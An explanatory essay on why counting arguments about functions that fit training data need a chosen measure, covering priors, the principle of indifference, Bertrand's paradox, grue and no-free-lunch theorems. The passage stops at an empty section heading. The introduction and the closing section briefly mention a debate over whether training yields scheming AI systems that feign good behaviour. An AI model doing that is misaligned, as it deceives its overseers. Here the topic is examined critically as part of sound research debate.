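# Counting the functions that fit the data: why a measure must be chosen first in explaining neural network generalisation

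## What does "most functions that fit the data" mean?

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from examples. In supervised learning, the most common type, each example pairs an input with its correct output, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it, or two numbers with their sum. These pairs are the training data, and the aim is to find a rule that also gives correct outputs for other inputs. An enormous number of rules fit any finite set of examples, and most of them give wrong answers nearly everywhere else. People have often inferred that a system flexible enough to adopt any of these rules will probably adopt a bad one. This is a counting argument, an inference from "there are more possibilities of kind X" to "kind X is more likely". Before the rise of deep learning, it was a standard reason to distrust models with more adjustable numbers than examples. More recently,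 it has come up in a dispute over whether training will produce AI systems that scheme, meaning that they feign good behaviour to pursue other aims. Neural networks are hard to reconcile with the argument, because they are flexible enough to adopt almost any rule and yet usually predict well. Where the inference goes wrong depends on what "most" means, which is undefined until someone specifies how to measure the possibilities.

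### Functions, programs and weights

A function assigns one output to every possible input, so a lookup table and a formula that agree on every input are the same function. A program is a text of instructions in a programming language. Many programs compute the same function, since a programmer can always add a line that has no effect. A neural network computes a function by passing the input through layers of simple arithmetic units. Its outputs depend on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the error on the training data. The standard procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

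A fitting function is one that agrees with every training example, and a network that computes one interpolates the data. The goal is generalisation, which means correct output on inputs that were not in the training data, and it is harder to achieve than fitting. A common failure is overfitting, where a model captures accidents of the examples and so predicts badly on other inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, recall a quip Enrico Fermi attributed to John von Neumann, that with four parameters he could fit an elephant, and with five he could make it wiggle its trunk. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) describe the resulting puzzle in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Countless settings of the weights bring the training error to zero, and only some of these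 generalise, yet SGD routinely finds ones that do, for reasons that remain unclear.

Some weight settings fit the training data but generalise badly. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing poorly on held-out examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on the test data, and their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds. So we can't explain why trained networks generalise by supposing that they are unable to represent functions that generalise badly.

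### Why the data cannot settle it

David Hume set out the problem of induction, which is how to justify inferences from past examples to new cases, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again in 1748. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished the people who ate it, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Hume asked what reasoning supports that expectation. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his answer as a dilemma. Reasoning without appeal to experience cannot support the expectation, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and reasoning from experience is circular, because it assumes that new cases will resemble old ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) applies this to machine learning and concludes that any method making meaningful predictions starts with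 an inductive bias from outside the data. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some fitting functions to others.

A small example shows the gap exactly. A function takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. Its table has four rows, one for each pair of input values, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible functions. Suppose a learner has received three of the four rows, all with output 0.

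| *a* | *b* | Output in the data | "Always 0" | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | missing | 0 | 1 |

Each row halves the number of functions that fit, from 16 to 8 to 4 to 2. The remaining two are AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the function that always gives 0. They differ only on the fourth row, so the three known rows give no way to choose between them.

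Someone who thinks "always 0" and AND are equally likely will put the chance of a 1 in the last row at one half. Someone who thinks "always 0" is three times as likely as AND will put it at one quarter. Both have used the data correctly, and so could someone who chose any other probability from 0 to 1. The table also doesn't show which of the two functions generalises, because that depends on the true output in the missing row. Pakman and colleagues make the same point about networks, that how well a network generalises depends on the function it is supposed to find as well as on the training set.

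Larger tables work the same way but have many more functions. With *b* binary inputs, there are 2^*b* rows and 2^(2^*b*) functions. Four inputs, such as the pixels of a tiny black-and-white image, give 65,536 functions. Seven give 2^128, about 3 × 10^38. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 rows of a seven-input table, which leaves 2^64, or roughly 2 × 10^19, functions that fit. Ebtekar and colleagues give the general formula: if there are *n* possible inputs (rows) and *k* possible outputs, and the learner has the correct output for *m* of the inputs, then exactly *k*^(*n* − *m*) functions fit. For the four-row table above, that is 2^(4 − 3) = 2.

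### Measure, prior and posterior

A measure assigns sizes to sets of possibilities so that the combined size of sets with no members in common is the sum of their sizes. Length, area and volume are measures, as are a plain count of members and a count that gives some members more weight than others. A probability measure has a total size of 1. "Most possibilities are of kind X" means that the possibilities of kind X take up most of the total size under some measure.

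With a finite list the plain count is so natural that it hardly looks like a choice. Infinite collections take that comfort away. Belrose and Pope cite a well-known 2006 textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, for the case of polynomials: infinitely many of them pass exactly through a given set of data points, and "almost all" of these are terrible at extrapolating. Suppose that one polynomial, *g*, passes through the data points *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and also predicts well. Then

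*g*(*x*) + *c*(*x* − *x*₁)(*x* − *x*₂)…(*x* − *x*ₙ)

passes through the same points for every value of *c*, because the added term is zero at each of them. When *c* is tiny the curve stays close to *g* over any bounded range, and when *c* is large it swings far away between the points and beyond them. There are infinitely many tiny values and infinitely many large ones, so a bare count cannot say which kind is more common. If *c* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000, nearly all the curves are bad. A distribution bunched tightly enough around zero makes nearly all of them good.

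A prior is a probability measure over hypotheses that someone fixes before seeing the data. Here the hypotheses are functions, and P(*f*) is the prior probability of the function *f*. The posterior is what remains after the data, which we can call *S*, have ruled out every function that disagrees with them. For each *f* that fits *S*,

P(*f* | *S*) = P(*f*) / P(*S*),

and for every other function the posterior is zero. P(*S*) is the total prior of all the fitting functions, or in other words the chance that a function drawn from the prior would fit the data at all. Dividing by it brings the total back to 1. (When the data may contain errors, one reweights the functions by how well they fit instead of striking them out.)

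In the two-input table, a prior that gives each of the 16 functions 1/16 makes P(*S*) equal to 1/8, and AND gets a posterior of 1/2. If the prior instead gives 0.3 to "always 0", 0.1 to AND, and 0.6 to the other fourteen functions together, then P(*S*) is 0.4 and AND gets 0.1 / 0.4, or 1/4. How the 0.6 was divided makes no difference, because the data eliminated all fourteen of those functions. The ratio of "always 0" to AND is still 3 to 1. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, state the general result that, for a fixed training set, all the variation in the posterior among fitting functions comes from the prior.

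### How a network gets a prior

A neural network's prior over functions comes about indirectly, through the weights, without anyone assigning each function a probability. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) named this link the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The map takes each setting θ of the weights to the function that the network then computes. It is many-to-one, so different settings can give the same function.

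Now put a probability measure μ on the weights. The usual choice is a simple one such as the bell curve from which engineers draw a network's starting weights. Draw a setting at random, record the function that results, and repeat. The long-run frequencies are the induced prior:

P(*f*) = μ{θ : network θ computes *f*}.

The expression in braces is the set of all weight settings that give *f*, and μ is its size. The forum post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* describes a map of weight space on which every point is labelled with the function computed there. The points with the same label form that function's territory, and a function with twice the territory of another is twice as likely to come up. The definition doesn't require the territories to be equal, and even for a very small network on the two-input table, "always 0" and AND have territories of quite different sizes.

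When outputs can be any real number, as in a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, a single exact function usually has probability zero, for the same reason that a single point on a line has no length. A set of functions can still have positive probability. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, therefore define the induced prior as the probability that random weights give a function inside a set *B*. For example, *B* might contain every function whose forecast for a particular day lies between 20 and 21 degrees.

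The other way around the difficulty is to consider only how functions behave on finitely many inputs. In their 2020 experiments, Mingard and colleagues turned each network's output into a 0 or a 1 and identified a function by its string of labels on a fixed set of test images, which they describe as a coarse-graining. Two networks that agree on every image in the set count as the same function, even if they disagree on other images, and the probabilities become large enough to estimate by sampling. However, the list of functions then depends on which images the experimenters picked.

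### The argument and its unannounced step

The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the basic form of a counting argument: the space we are drawing from contains many more Xs than Ys, so we are much more likely to get Xs unless we have a strong reason to expect Ys. The argument has the following steps when applied to learning from examples.

1. Very many functions fit the training data.
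2. Only a few of them generalise.
3. So a function that fits the training data probably does not generalise.
4. Training produces a network whose function fits the training data.
5. So the trained network probably does not generalise.

The opening two premises are true in any realistic case if they are read as statements about numbers of functions. Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set had 992 problems. The number of functions that fit those 992 problems has about 430 million digits. The fraction of these functions that get more than half of the test problems right was too small for standard high-precision software to compute.

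Step 3 introduces a measure without stating it. Steps 1 and 2 count functions, but step 3 is about probability, and a count gives a probability only if every function is equally probable. Belrose and Pope identify the missing premise as the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Step 5 draws a conclusion about what a particular training procedure does, so it also requires that procedure to select functions roughly in proportion to these equal weights. It would not be enough for equal weights to be a sensible way for an onlooker to express ignorance. *counting arguments in ai safety* puts this difficulty in terms of randomness, arguing that the word "random" means nothing until one knows something about the sampling process.

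The conclusion was false for the addition network, which did generalise to problems outside its training set. Steps 1, 2 and 4 were true of the network, so the error must be in the equal weighting or in the assumption that training follows it. This rules out the uniform measure over functions as a description of what training does, but doesn't show which measure, if any, would describe it better.

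There are three obvious places to put a measure. The argument as it stands puts it on functions and counts each one once. A second option is to put it on weights, so that a function counts in proportion to the volume of weight settings that produce it. This can reverse the conclusion. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider a network whose weights are drawn uniformly, within fixed bounds, from all the settings that fit the data. They prove that if a smaller network could also have explained the data, the settings that generalise well can occupy far more volume than those that generalise poorly. Pakman and colleagues test a broader claim, the volume hypothesis, which holds that among weight settings with zero training error, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) also defines interpolators as points in weight space, and asks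 whether "most" of them share a typical level of performance.

The remaining candidate is the space of programs. There are infinitely many programs, so they cannot all have equal probability, and people usually give short programs more probability than long ones. Ebtekar and colleagues defend a version of this. A function's prior is then the total probability of the programs that compute it, much as its prior in a network is the total probability of the weight settings that compute it. For the missing row of the two-input table, counting functions equally gives AND a probability of one half. The spaces of weights and programs give no probability until someone has also chosen a distribution for the weights or a programming language in which to measure length.

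## Why does treating all possibilities equally give conflicting answers?

The principle of indifference turns a count of possibilities into probabilities. *Indifference*, a chapter of van Fraassen's 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*, traces it to a memorandum that Leibniz wrote in 1678. Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) gives a simple argument for it. Suppose that a probability measures how much reason a person has to believe something. Someone with no reason to prefer one alternative to another has equal reason to believe each, so the two are equally probable.

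Read this way, the principle describes a person's information and does not predict how often things will happen. *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (Carnap, 1955) illustrates the difference with an observer who knows that a die is loaded but not which face it favours. She should still give each face a probability of 1/6, because any other choice would be arbitrary, even though she knows that the faces will not come up equally often.

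The principle of indifference doesn't specify which alternatives to treat as equally likely. Carnap gives the example of an urn in which every ball is blue, red or yellow, in unknown numbers. If we treat blue and not-blue as equally likely, blue gets probability 1/2, and red and yellow get 1/4 each. If we start with red and not-red instead, red gets 1/2 and blue gets 1/4. Most people would give each colour 1/3 because listing the three colours separately seems natural, but this sense of what is natural helps much less with continuous quantities.

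### Chords and cubes

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. A chord is a straight line joining two points on the circumference. Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, so the chords longer than a side are those that pass closer to the centre. If the radius is 1 and *d* is the chord's distance from the centre, the problem is to find the probability that *d* is less than 1/2.

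If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, we can rotate the triangle to put a corner at one of them. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the triangle's side only if its other end lands on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3. If we instead pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the chord is long enough when the point lies in the half nearer the centre, so the probability is 1/2. If we pick a random point anywhere in the disc and draw the chord with that point as its midpoint, the point must fall in an inner disc of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4. Bertrand concluded that the question is badly posed and that none of the three answers is either correct or false.

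Van Fraassen gives a simpler case. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm? If all edge lengths are equally likely, it is 1/2. But the faces have areas of up to 4 cm², and an edge of at most 1 cm means an area of at most 1 cm², so treating all areas as equally likely gives 1/4. The volumes go up to 8 cm³, and treating those as equally likely gives 1/8. All three answers use the same information about the factory.

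One formula explains both cases. Let *p*(*x*) be the density of a quantity *x*, meaning its probability per unit of *x*, and let *y* be another quantity that *x* determines one-to-one. A small interval of *x* and the matching interval of *y* contain the same cases, so they must have the same probability, even though their widths may differ. The density of *y* is therefore

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*x*) |d*x*/d*y*|.

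If *p* is constant, *q* is constant only when d*x*/d*y* is too, as in a change from centimetres to inches. For the cubes, a uniform edge length *s* has density 1/2 between 0 and 2 cm. The volume is *v* = *s*³, so the formula gives it density 1/(6*v*^(2/3)), which is 1/6 at 1 cm³ and 1/24 at 8 cm³. Someone who treats all edge lengths as equally likely because they claim to know nothing about them must therefore treat a volume near 1 cm³ as four times as likely as one near 8 cm³.

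Each method of choosing a random chord makes a different function of *d* uniform. Choosing a random midpoint makes *d*² uniform, because a fraction *d*² of the disc lies within a distance *d* of the centre. Choosing two random endpoints makes the angle between the radii to those endpoints uniform.

| What is uniform | Density of *d* | Probability that *d* < 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| The distance *d* | 1 | 1/2 |
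| The midpoint's position in the disc | 2*d* | 1/4 |
| The position of the endpoints | 2/(π√(1 − *d*²)) | 1/3 |

The same conflict can arise with network weights. An engineer can store a weight *w* directly, or store a number *u* and have the network use *w* = *u*³. Both versions can compute the same functions, but drawing *u* uniformly does not make *w* uniform, so the two versions can assign different prior probabilities to the same function.

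Most commentators agree with Bertrand that the problem has no answer until someone specifies what is uniformly distributed. Van Fraassen points out that this response gives up the principle of indifference. The principle was supposed to turn an incomplete description into a definite probability, and it would be unnecessary if the description included the distribution.

### Ten heads in a row

The choice of what to treat equally can also determine whether evidence has any effect. Suppose an unfamiliar coin has landed heads ten times in ten tosses. What is the probability of heads on the eleventh toss?

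We might give equal weight to every sequence of eleven coin tosses. Of the 2^11 = 2,048 sequences, only two begin with ten heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so the probability of another head is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 after ten tails. A sequence of tosses is a function from toss number to result, so weighting sequences equally is again weighting functions equally. The no-free-lunch theorems concern the effect of this weighting on learning in general.

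Or we might give equal weight to every frequency. Eleven tosses can contain anything from 0 to 11 heads. Each of these twelve totals gets 1/12, shared equally among the sequences that have that total. Only one sequence has eleven heads, so it keeps the whole 1/12. Ten heads followed by a tail is one of eleven sequences with ten heads, so it gets 1/132. The all-heads sequence is now eleven times as probable as the only other sequence that fits the data, and the probability of another head is 11/12. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, this weighting gives

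P(next toss is heads) = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2),

which is Laplace's rule of succession.

Giving every sequence equal weight amounts to assuming that we know the coin is fair, as Huemer notes, although it may look like the more modest assumption. About 96% of the sequences of 100 tosses have between 40 and 60 heads, so a person who weights them equally is nearly certain before the first toss that the results will be fairly even. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of 1,000 ravens, of which the first 100 turn out to be black. If every way of colouring the other 900 black or white is equally likely, the probability that they are all black is 1/2^900, or less than 1 in 10^270.

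Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), treats the two weightings as competing bases for a logic of evidence. A state description specifies which properties each individual has, and a structure description specifies only how many individuals have each combination of properties. Four balls, each black or white, have 16 state descriptions and 5 structure descriptions. Suppose the first three balls are black, white and black. Weighting the state descriptions equally gives the fourth a 1/2 chance of being black. Weighting the structure descriptions equally, then dividing each one's weight equally among its state descriptions, gives 3/5, which agrees with Laplace's rule.

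Carnap rejected the first measure, which Charles Sanders Peirce and Ludwig Wittgenstein had both proposed, because anyone who used it would never let experience affect their expectations. He adopted the second, but didn't think that indifference justified it. Structure descriptions differ conspicuously in their logical features, so he saw no ground for simply declaring them equal, and he thought the only reason to adopt the measure was its consequences. In 1955 he named the consequence he wanted: other things being equal, an event should be more probable the more often similar events have happened. By then he had found that infinitely many measures have this property. Requiring that learning be possible therefore rules out equal weight on state descriptions but doesn't determine which measure should replace it.

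### Grue

Both of Carnap's measures also depend on how a language divides up the properties. He considers four balls that may be blue or white, and the hypothesis that all four are white. Equal weight on state descriptions gives this hypothesis a probability of 1/16, and equal weight on structure descriptions gives it 1/5. If the language distinguishes dark blue from light blue, these become 1/81 and 1/15, even though the hypothesis is only about white. To avoid this, Carnap proposed fixing one division in advance, consisting of all the properties that an investigator can or wants to distinguish.

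The effect of the division can shrink as data accumulate. Suppose a language has *K* basic kinds, *w* of which have a given property, and *k* of *n* observations have shown that property. Carnap's preferred measure then replaces Laplace's rule with (*k* + *w*)/(*n* + *K*) as the probability that the next observation will show it. After ten white balls in a row, the probability that the next is white is 11/12 in the two-colour language and 11/13 in the three-colour one. Both probabilities approach the observed frequency as the sample grows.

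Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) described a conflict that more data would not remove. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say the start of 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. If a thousand emeralds examined so far have all been green, they have all been grue too. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 1,001/1,002 that the first new emerald examined after the date will be green, and the same probability that it will be grue, which would make it blue. Examining more emeralds before 2050 raises both probabilities.

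Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. Suppose someone grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. They would define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, and would find our word strange. What counts as continuing a pattern therefore depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. A similar question arises about the choice of programming language when people measure the length of programs.

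The same trick works on the coin. Say that a toss comes up "hails" if it is one of the first ten and lands heads, or a later one and lands tails. Each sequence of heads and tails has exactly one translation into the new vocabulary, so equal weight on sequences gives the same probabilities as before. But the frequencies change. Ten heads followed by a tail is now eleven hails in a row, so after ten heads, equal weight on the number of hails gives a tail on the next toss a probability of 11/12. Equal weight on frequencies can learn from past tosses, which equal weight on sequences cannot, but its predictions depend on which vocabulary someone chooses first.

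One response is that green is a more natural property than grue, in the sense David Lewis popularised in the 1980s. This would give us a preferred vocabulary, but we would still need a reason to expect the world's regularities to be simple in it. The emeralds examined before 2050 can't provide that reason, because they fit both words equally well.

### Repair by symmetry

In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that Bertrand's question has a definite answer. He pictured someone tossing long straws onto a floor with a circle drawn on it. The question doesn't specify the circle's size or position, or an observer's viewing direction. Jaynes reasoned that if there is a single right answer, it can't depend on any of these. Two observers with slightly different circles have the same information, so they must use the same distribution.

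All three of Bertrand's methods already treat every direction alike, so requiring the same answer when the circle is rotated doesn't help choose between them. Jaynes showed that if the answer must also stay the same when the circle changes size, the probability that the chord's distance from the centre is below a fraction *d* of the radius must be *d^q* for some positive number *q*. This rules out random endpoints but allows a random distance (*q* = 1) and a random midpoint (*q* = 2). Requiring the same answer when the circle is moved sideways leaves only *q* = 1, so the answer to Bertrand's question is 1/2.

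Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then stood over a five-inch circle and tossed broom straws at it. The 128 straws that crossed the circle fitted the predicted distribution of chord lengths very closely. Jaynes argued that a person who can barely hit the circle isn't skilled enough to produce one pattern on it and another on a circle slightly to the side. He accepted that a precise machine could produce any distribution. Someone who chose the endpoints by spinning a pointer twice would get 1/3. The experiment is therefore good evidence about clumsy tossing, but much weaker evidence for a general method of turning ignorance into probabilities.

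Drory (2015) argues that even for the chord problem, the symmetries do not determine a single answer. To write the symmetries as equations, we have to imagine a process that selects the chords, and different processes lead to different equations. Drory argues that all three of Bertrand's answers can therefore satisfy the same symmetries.

The method has mixed success with other problems. When a quantity must be positive and the choice of unit doesn't matter, symmetry requires the log-uniform measure, which gives the interval from *a* to *b* a size of log *b* − log *a*. Van Fraassen applies it to cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm. The probability that the edge is under 2 cm is log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. The face area lies between 1 and 9 cm², and the probability that it is under 4 cm² is log 4/log 9, which is the same number because squaring a length doubles its logarithm and the factor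 of two cancels. But this doesn't solve the original problem, where edges can be arbitrarily short, because the log-uniform measure of the range from 0 to 2 is infinite.

It also fails on an old puzzle about wine and water. A glass holds 10 cc of the two liquids, with at least 1 cc of each, and we want the probability that at least half is water. Van Fraassen, drawing on work by Peter Milne, gets 0.267 by applying the log-uniform measure to the proportion of water, but 0.5 by applying it to the ratio of wine to water. Jaynes didn't see how to treat this puzzle unambiguously. He suggested that it might leave so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy all the resulting symmetries.

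### Repair by explanatory order

Huemer proposes to resolve such conflicts by applying indifference only to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. In this order, for example, causes come before their effects and parts before wholes. Suppose Sue drives 100 miles in between one and two hours. Treating all durations equally gives a probability of 1/2 that she took less than an hour and a half. Her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour, and treating all speeds equally gives 2/3 instead. Huemer chooses 2/3 because her speed determined how long the journey took.

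For the coin, he argues that the tosses have a fixed objective chance *c* of landing heads, and that this chance helps to explain the results. Indifference should therefore apply to *c*, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of *n* heads in a row is then the average of *c^n*, which is 1/(*n* + 1), so the probability of an eleventh head after ten is (1/12)/(1/11) = 11/12. This agrees with Laplace's rule, and the argument gives a reason for preferring that rule to equal weight on sequences.

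The reason depends on a disputed view of the laws of nature. On the view that Huemer associates with Hume and Lewis, laws and chances only summarise what happens. Individual events are then more basic than chances, so the same principle gives every sequence equal weight and makes learning impossible. Huemer counts this against the Humean view, though a convinced Humean could just as well count it against his principle.

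Huemer also acknowledges a problem with strict laws. If every value of *c* is equally likely, the value 1 has probability zero, and no amount of evidence can support a law that the coin always lands heads. He tries reserving a prior probability of 1/4 for this law and 1/4 for a law that the coin always lands tails. But a single head then raises the probability of a second to 5/6, which he finds hard to believe.

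Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, attacks the assumption that the chance of heads is the same on every toss. He considers a rival hypothesis that the chance was constant until now and will be zero from now on. Both hypotheses make the ten heads equally probable, so the evidence doesn't favour either. If they start with equal probability, the probability of another head tends towards 1/2 as the run gets longer. The rival hypothesis closely resembles grue, because it has a switch at the point where the observations stop.

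Smithson then looks for a fairer list of hypotheses and proposes every function that assigns a chance to each moment. He argues that, on any natural measure, exactly half of the functions compatible with a given past make the chance at the next moment greater than 1/2. This claim is too strong, because a measure that favours slowly changing chances would let a long run of heads count as evidence about the next toss, and such a measure isn't obviously unnatural. His argument shows that indifference doesn't lead to learning without an added assumption of stability, but it is less convincing as proof that indifference favours the sceptic. Smithson also doubts whether Huemer's principle settles the cube factory problem, where it isn't obvious which of the three quantities explains the others.

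### Giving up the principle

Van Fraassen considers it settled that no logical principle, including the principle of indifference, assigns unique probabilities. Belrose and Pope agree in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, and they also question the principle's best-known successes. Coins and dice give equal frequencies because people design them to, and most other things aren't designed that way. Even for a die, the principle works only if we count the faces it can land on, not every angle it can take in the air, because it almost never comes to rest on a corner.

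Many who do without the principle of indifference hold what Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls the "Bayesian establishment view", which goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, rationality requires a person's probabilities to be consistent and to change correctly in response to evidence, but it does not constrain the prior. The prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and these have no absolute justification.

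Subjective Bayesians avoid the paradoxes by holding that no prior is better than any other, but Huemer finds the consequences unacceptable. After 98 heads in a row, someone who weights sequences equally still gives the next head a probability of 1/2, while someone who weights frequencies equally gives it 99/100. They will never agree, however long the run becomes. Some theorems show that people with different priors converge as evidence accumulates, but Huemer notes that these theorems exclude the equal weighting of sequences from the start. He argues that if no prior is better than any other, no evidence could ever make a scientific theory probable. Subjective Bayesians can reply that evidence does make theories probable, given a prior that the person already accepts.

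## What happens when every function gets the same weight?

Giving every function the same weight causes one of two problems, depending on the inputs and outputs the functions can have. For some collections of functions, no probability measure treats them all alike, so "most functions" has no meaning. For others, a uniform measure exists but makes learning impossible, because the outputs in the data never change the probabilities of the outputs at other inputs.

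### A proof by counting

Suppose there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs, and a learner knows the correct output for *m* of the inputs, where *m* is less than *n*. Then *k*^(*n* − *m*) functions fit, because each of the other *n* − *m* inputs can have any of *k* values. Now pick an input *x*′ outside the data and a value *y*′. If the function must also give *y*′ at *x*′, we have one free choice fewer, so *k*^(*n* − *m* − 1) functions remain. Their share of all the fitting functions is

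*k*^(*n* − *m* − 1) / *k*^(*n* − *m*) = 1/*k*.

This holds for every value *y*′, whatever the data are. A learner who starts with equal weight on all functions will therefore give each value at an unseen input a probability of 1/*k*, the same as before seeing any data. By the same reasoning, any combination of values at *j* unseen inputs has a share of 1/*k*^*j*, so the unseen outputs are also independent of one another. Testing on extra examples doesn't help either. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a statistician who draws fitting functions at random until one passes such a test. That function is still uniformly random on every input outside the training data and the test.

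Their main example uses functions that turn a whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in the same range. The data are *f*(4) = 4, *f*(8) = 8 and *f*(11) = 11, and the task is to predict *f*(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit, and each of the 19 possible values of *f*(0) comes from about 15 quintillion of them. Most people would guess 0, because *f*₁(*x*) = *x* fits the data. But if we do arithmetic by keeping only the remainder after division by 19, so does

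*f*₂(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11),

which gives *f*₂(0) = 9.

In this arithmetic, *f*₁ belongs to the family of 361 functions of the form *a*₁*x* + *a*₀, and *f*₂ belongs to another family of 361, the functions *x*³ − 4*x*² + *a*₁*x* + *a*₀. Both families are small compared with the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and exactly one member of each fits the three examples. We might prefer *f*₁ because a small family is less likely to fit the data by luck, but the same reasoning applies to *f*₂. Although the second family may look rigged, Ebtekar and colleagues argue that without our intuitive preference for the first, the two cases are formally symmetric.

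Equal weight can still lead to learning if we apply it within a restricted family. Of the 130,321 polynomials, 19 fit the three examples, and each gives a different value for *f*(0), so the examples provide no information about *f*(0). A fourth example leaves only one polynomial, which predicts all the remaining outputs. Those predictions are reliable only if the true function is in the family.

### Wolpert's theorem

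In the 1990s David Wolpert extended this kind of reasoning from probabilities to learning algorithms, in what are now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. There are eight kinds of bowl, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds. There are four possibilities for the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, both predictions are right in one case, one is right in two cases, and neither is right in the last. Averaged over the four cases, the error is 1/2 for every method of prediction, including one that always predicts the opposite of what the data suggest.

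Wolpert's general version of the theorem also covers problems where chance affects the labels. A learning algorithm here is any fixed rule that turns training data into predictions, and the error is the proportion of wrong predictions on inputs outside the training data. Every algorithm has the same expected error under a uniform average over all possible learning problems, and that error is 1/2 when there are two labels.

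Cross-validation is the standard practice of choosing between methods by testing them on examples held back from training. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert imagines a scientist who instead picks the method that did worst on those examples. When every function gets the same weight, this scientist does as well, on average, as one who picks the method that did best.

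The uniform average soon drew criticism. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, who said that it describes "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Wolpert had replied by 1996 that changing the weights could favour one algorithm as easily as another, and that the algorithms tie again when averaged over all possible weightings. But this reply gives every weighting equal weight, which needs as much justification as giving every function equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that Wolpert has not justified the uniform average, and that his critics can reject it without proving another distribution correct.

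Wolpert wrote in 2020 that he uses a uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms, and that the theorems are not an argument for it. He thinks the lasting lesson is that an algorithm does well only if it suits the distribution of problems it will meet. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a similar lesson without averaging, from the result that every algorithm that uses only data fails on some problem where another algorithm succeeds. This weaker result is enough to show that learning needs an inductive bias, and Ebtekar and colleagues prove that learning a bias from past problems needs one too.

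### How rare the good functions are

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2020 experiments by Mingard and colleagues, put realistic numbers on the counting argument in an online discussion. Suppose there are ten classes of image, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. There are 10^60,000 ways to label all the images, and 10^10,000 of these agree with the training labels. If we draw one of these fitting functions uniformly, it has a 1/10 chance of being right on each test image, independently of the others. About 99.9% of the fitting functions therefore score between 9% and 11% on the test. The probability of a score above 50% is the sum of

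C(10,000, *j*) × (1/10)^*j* × (9/10)^(10,000 − *j*)

over all *j* from 5,001 to 10,000, where C(10,000, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* answers are right. The total is about 3 × 10^−2,222. Even so, about 3 × 10^7,778 fitting functions score above 50%, so the good functions are rare only as a proportion.

Skalse was answering a reader who had questioned his claim that most functions that fit the training data will not generalise well. The reader suggested encoding every function as points on the line between 0 and 1, and grouping the points whose functions give the same outputs. Simple functions would then take up more of the line, so in that sense most fitting functions might generalise well. Skalse replied that by "function" he meant an input-output relation, and counted the labellings. The reader then realised they had been thinking of computer programs, and that more programs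 compute a simple function than a complex one. The reader also asked whether simple functions get more weight in neural networks too, because more settings of the weights produce them.

The numbers are even more extreme for the four-digit addition network from *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Of about 1.10 × 10^430,100,828 possible functions, about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 fit the 992 training problems. Each training problem divides the count by 19,999, the number of possible sums, but all 992 together remove only 4,267 of its 430 million digits.

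If we test these functions on every problem outside the training set, the share that gets most of them right is roughly 10^−185,000,000. The trained network did generalise, and Belrose and Pope use this contrast to challenge a similar argument about scheming AI.

### When no uniform measure exists

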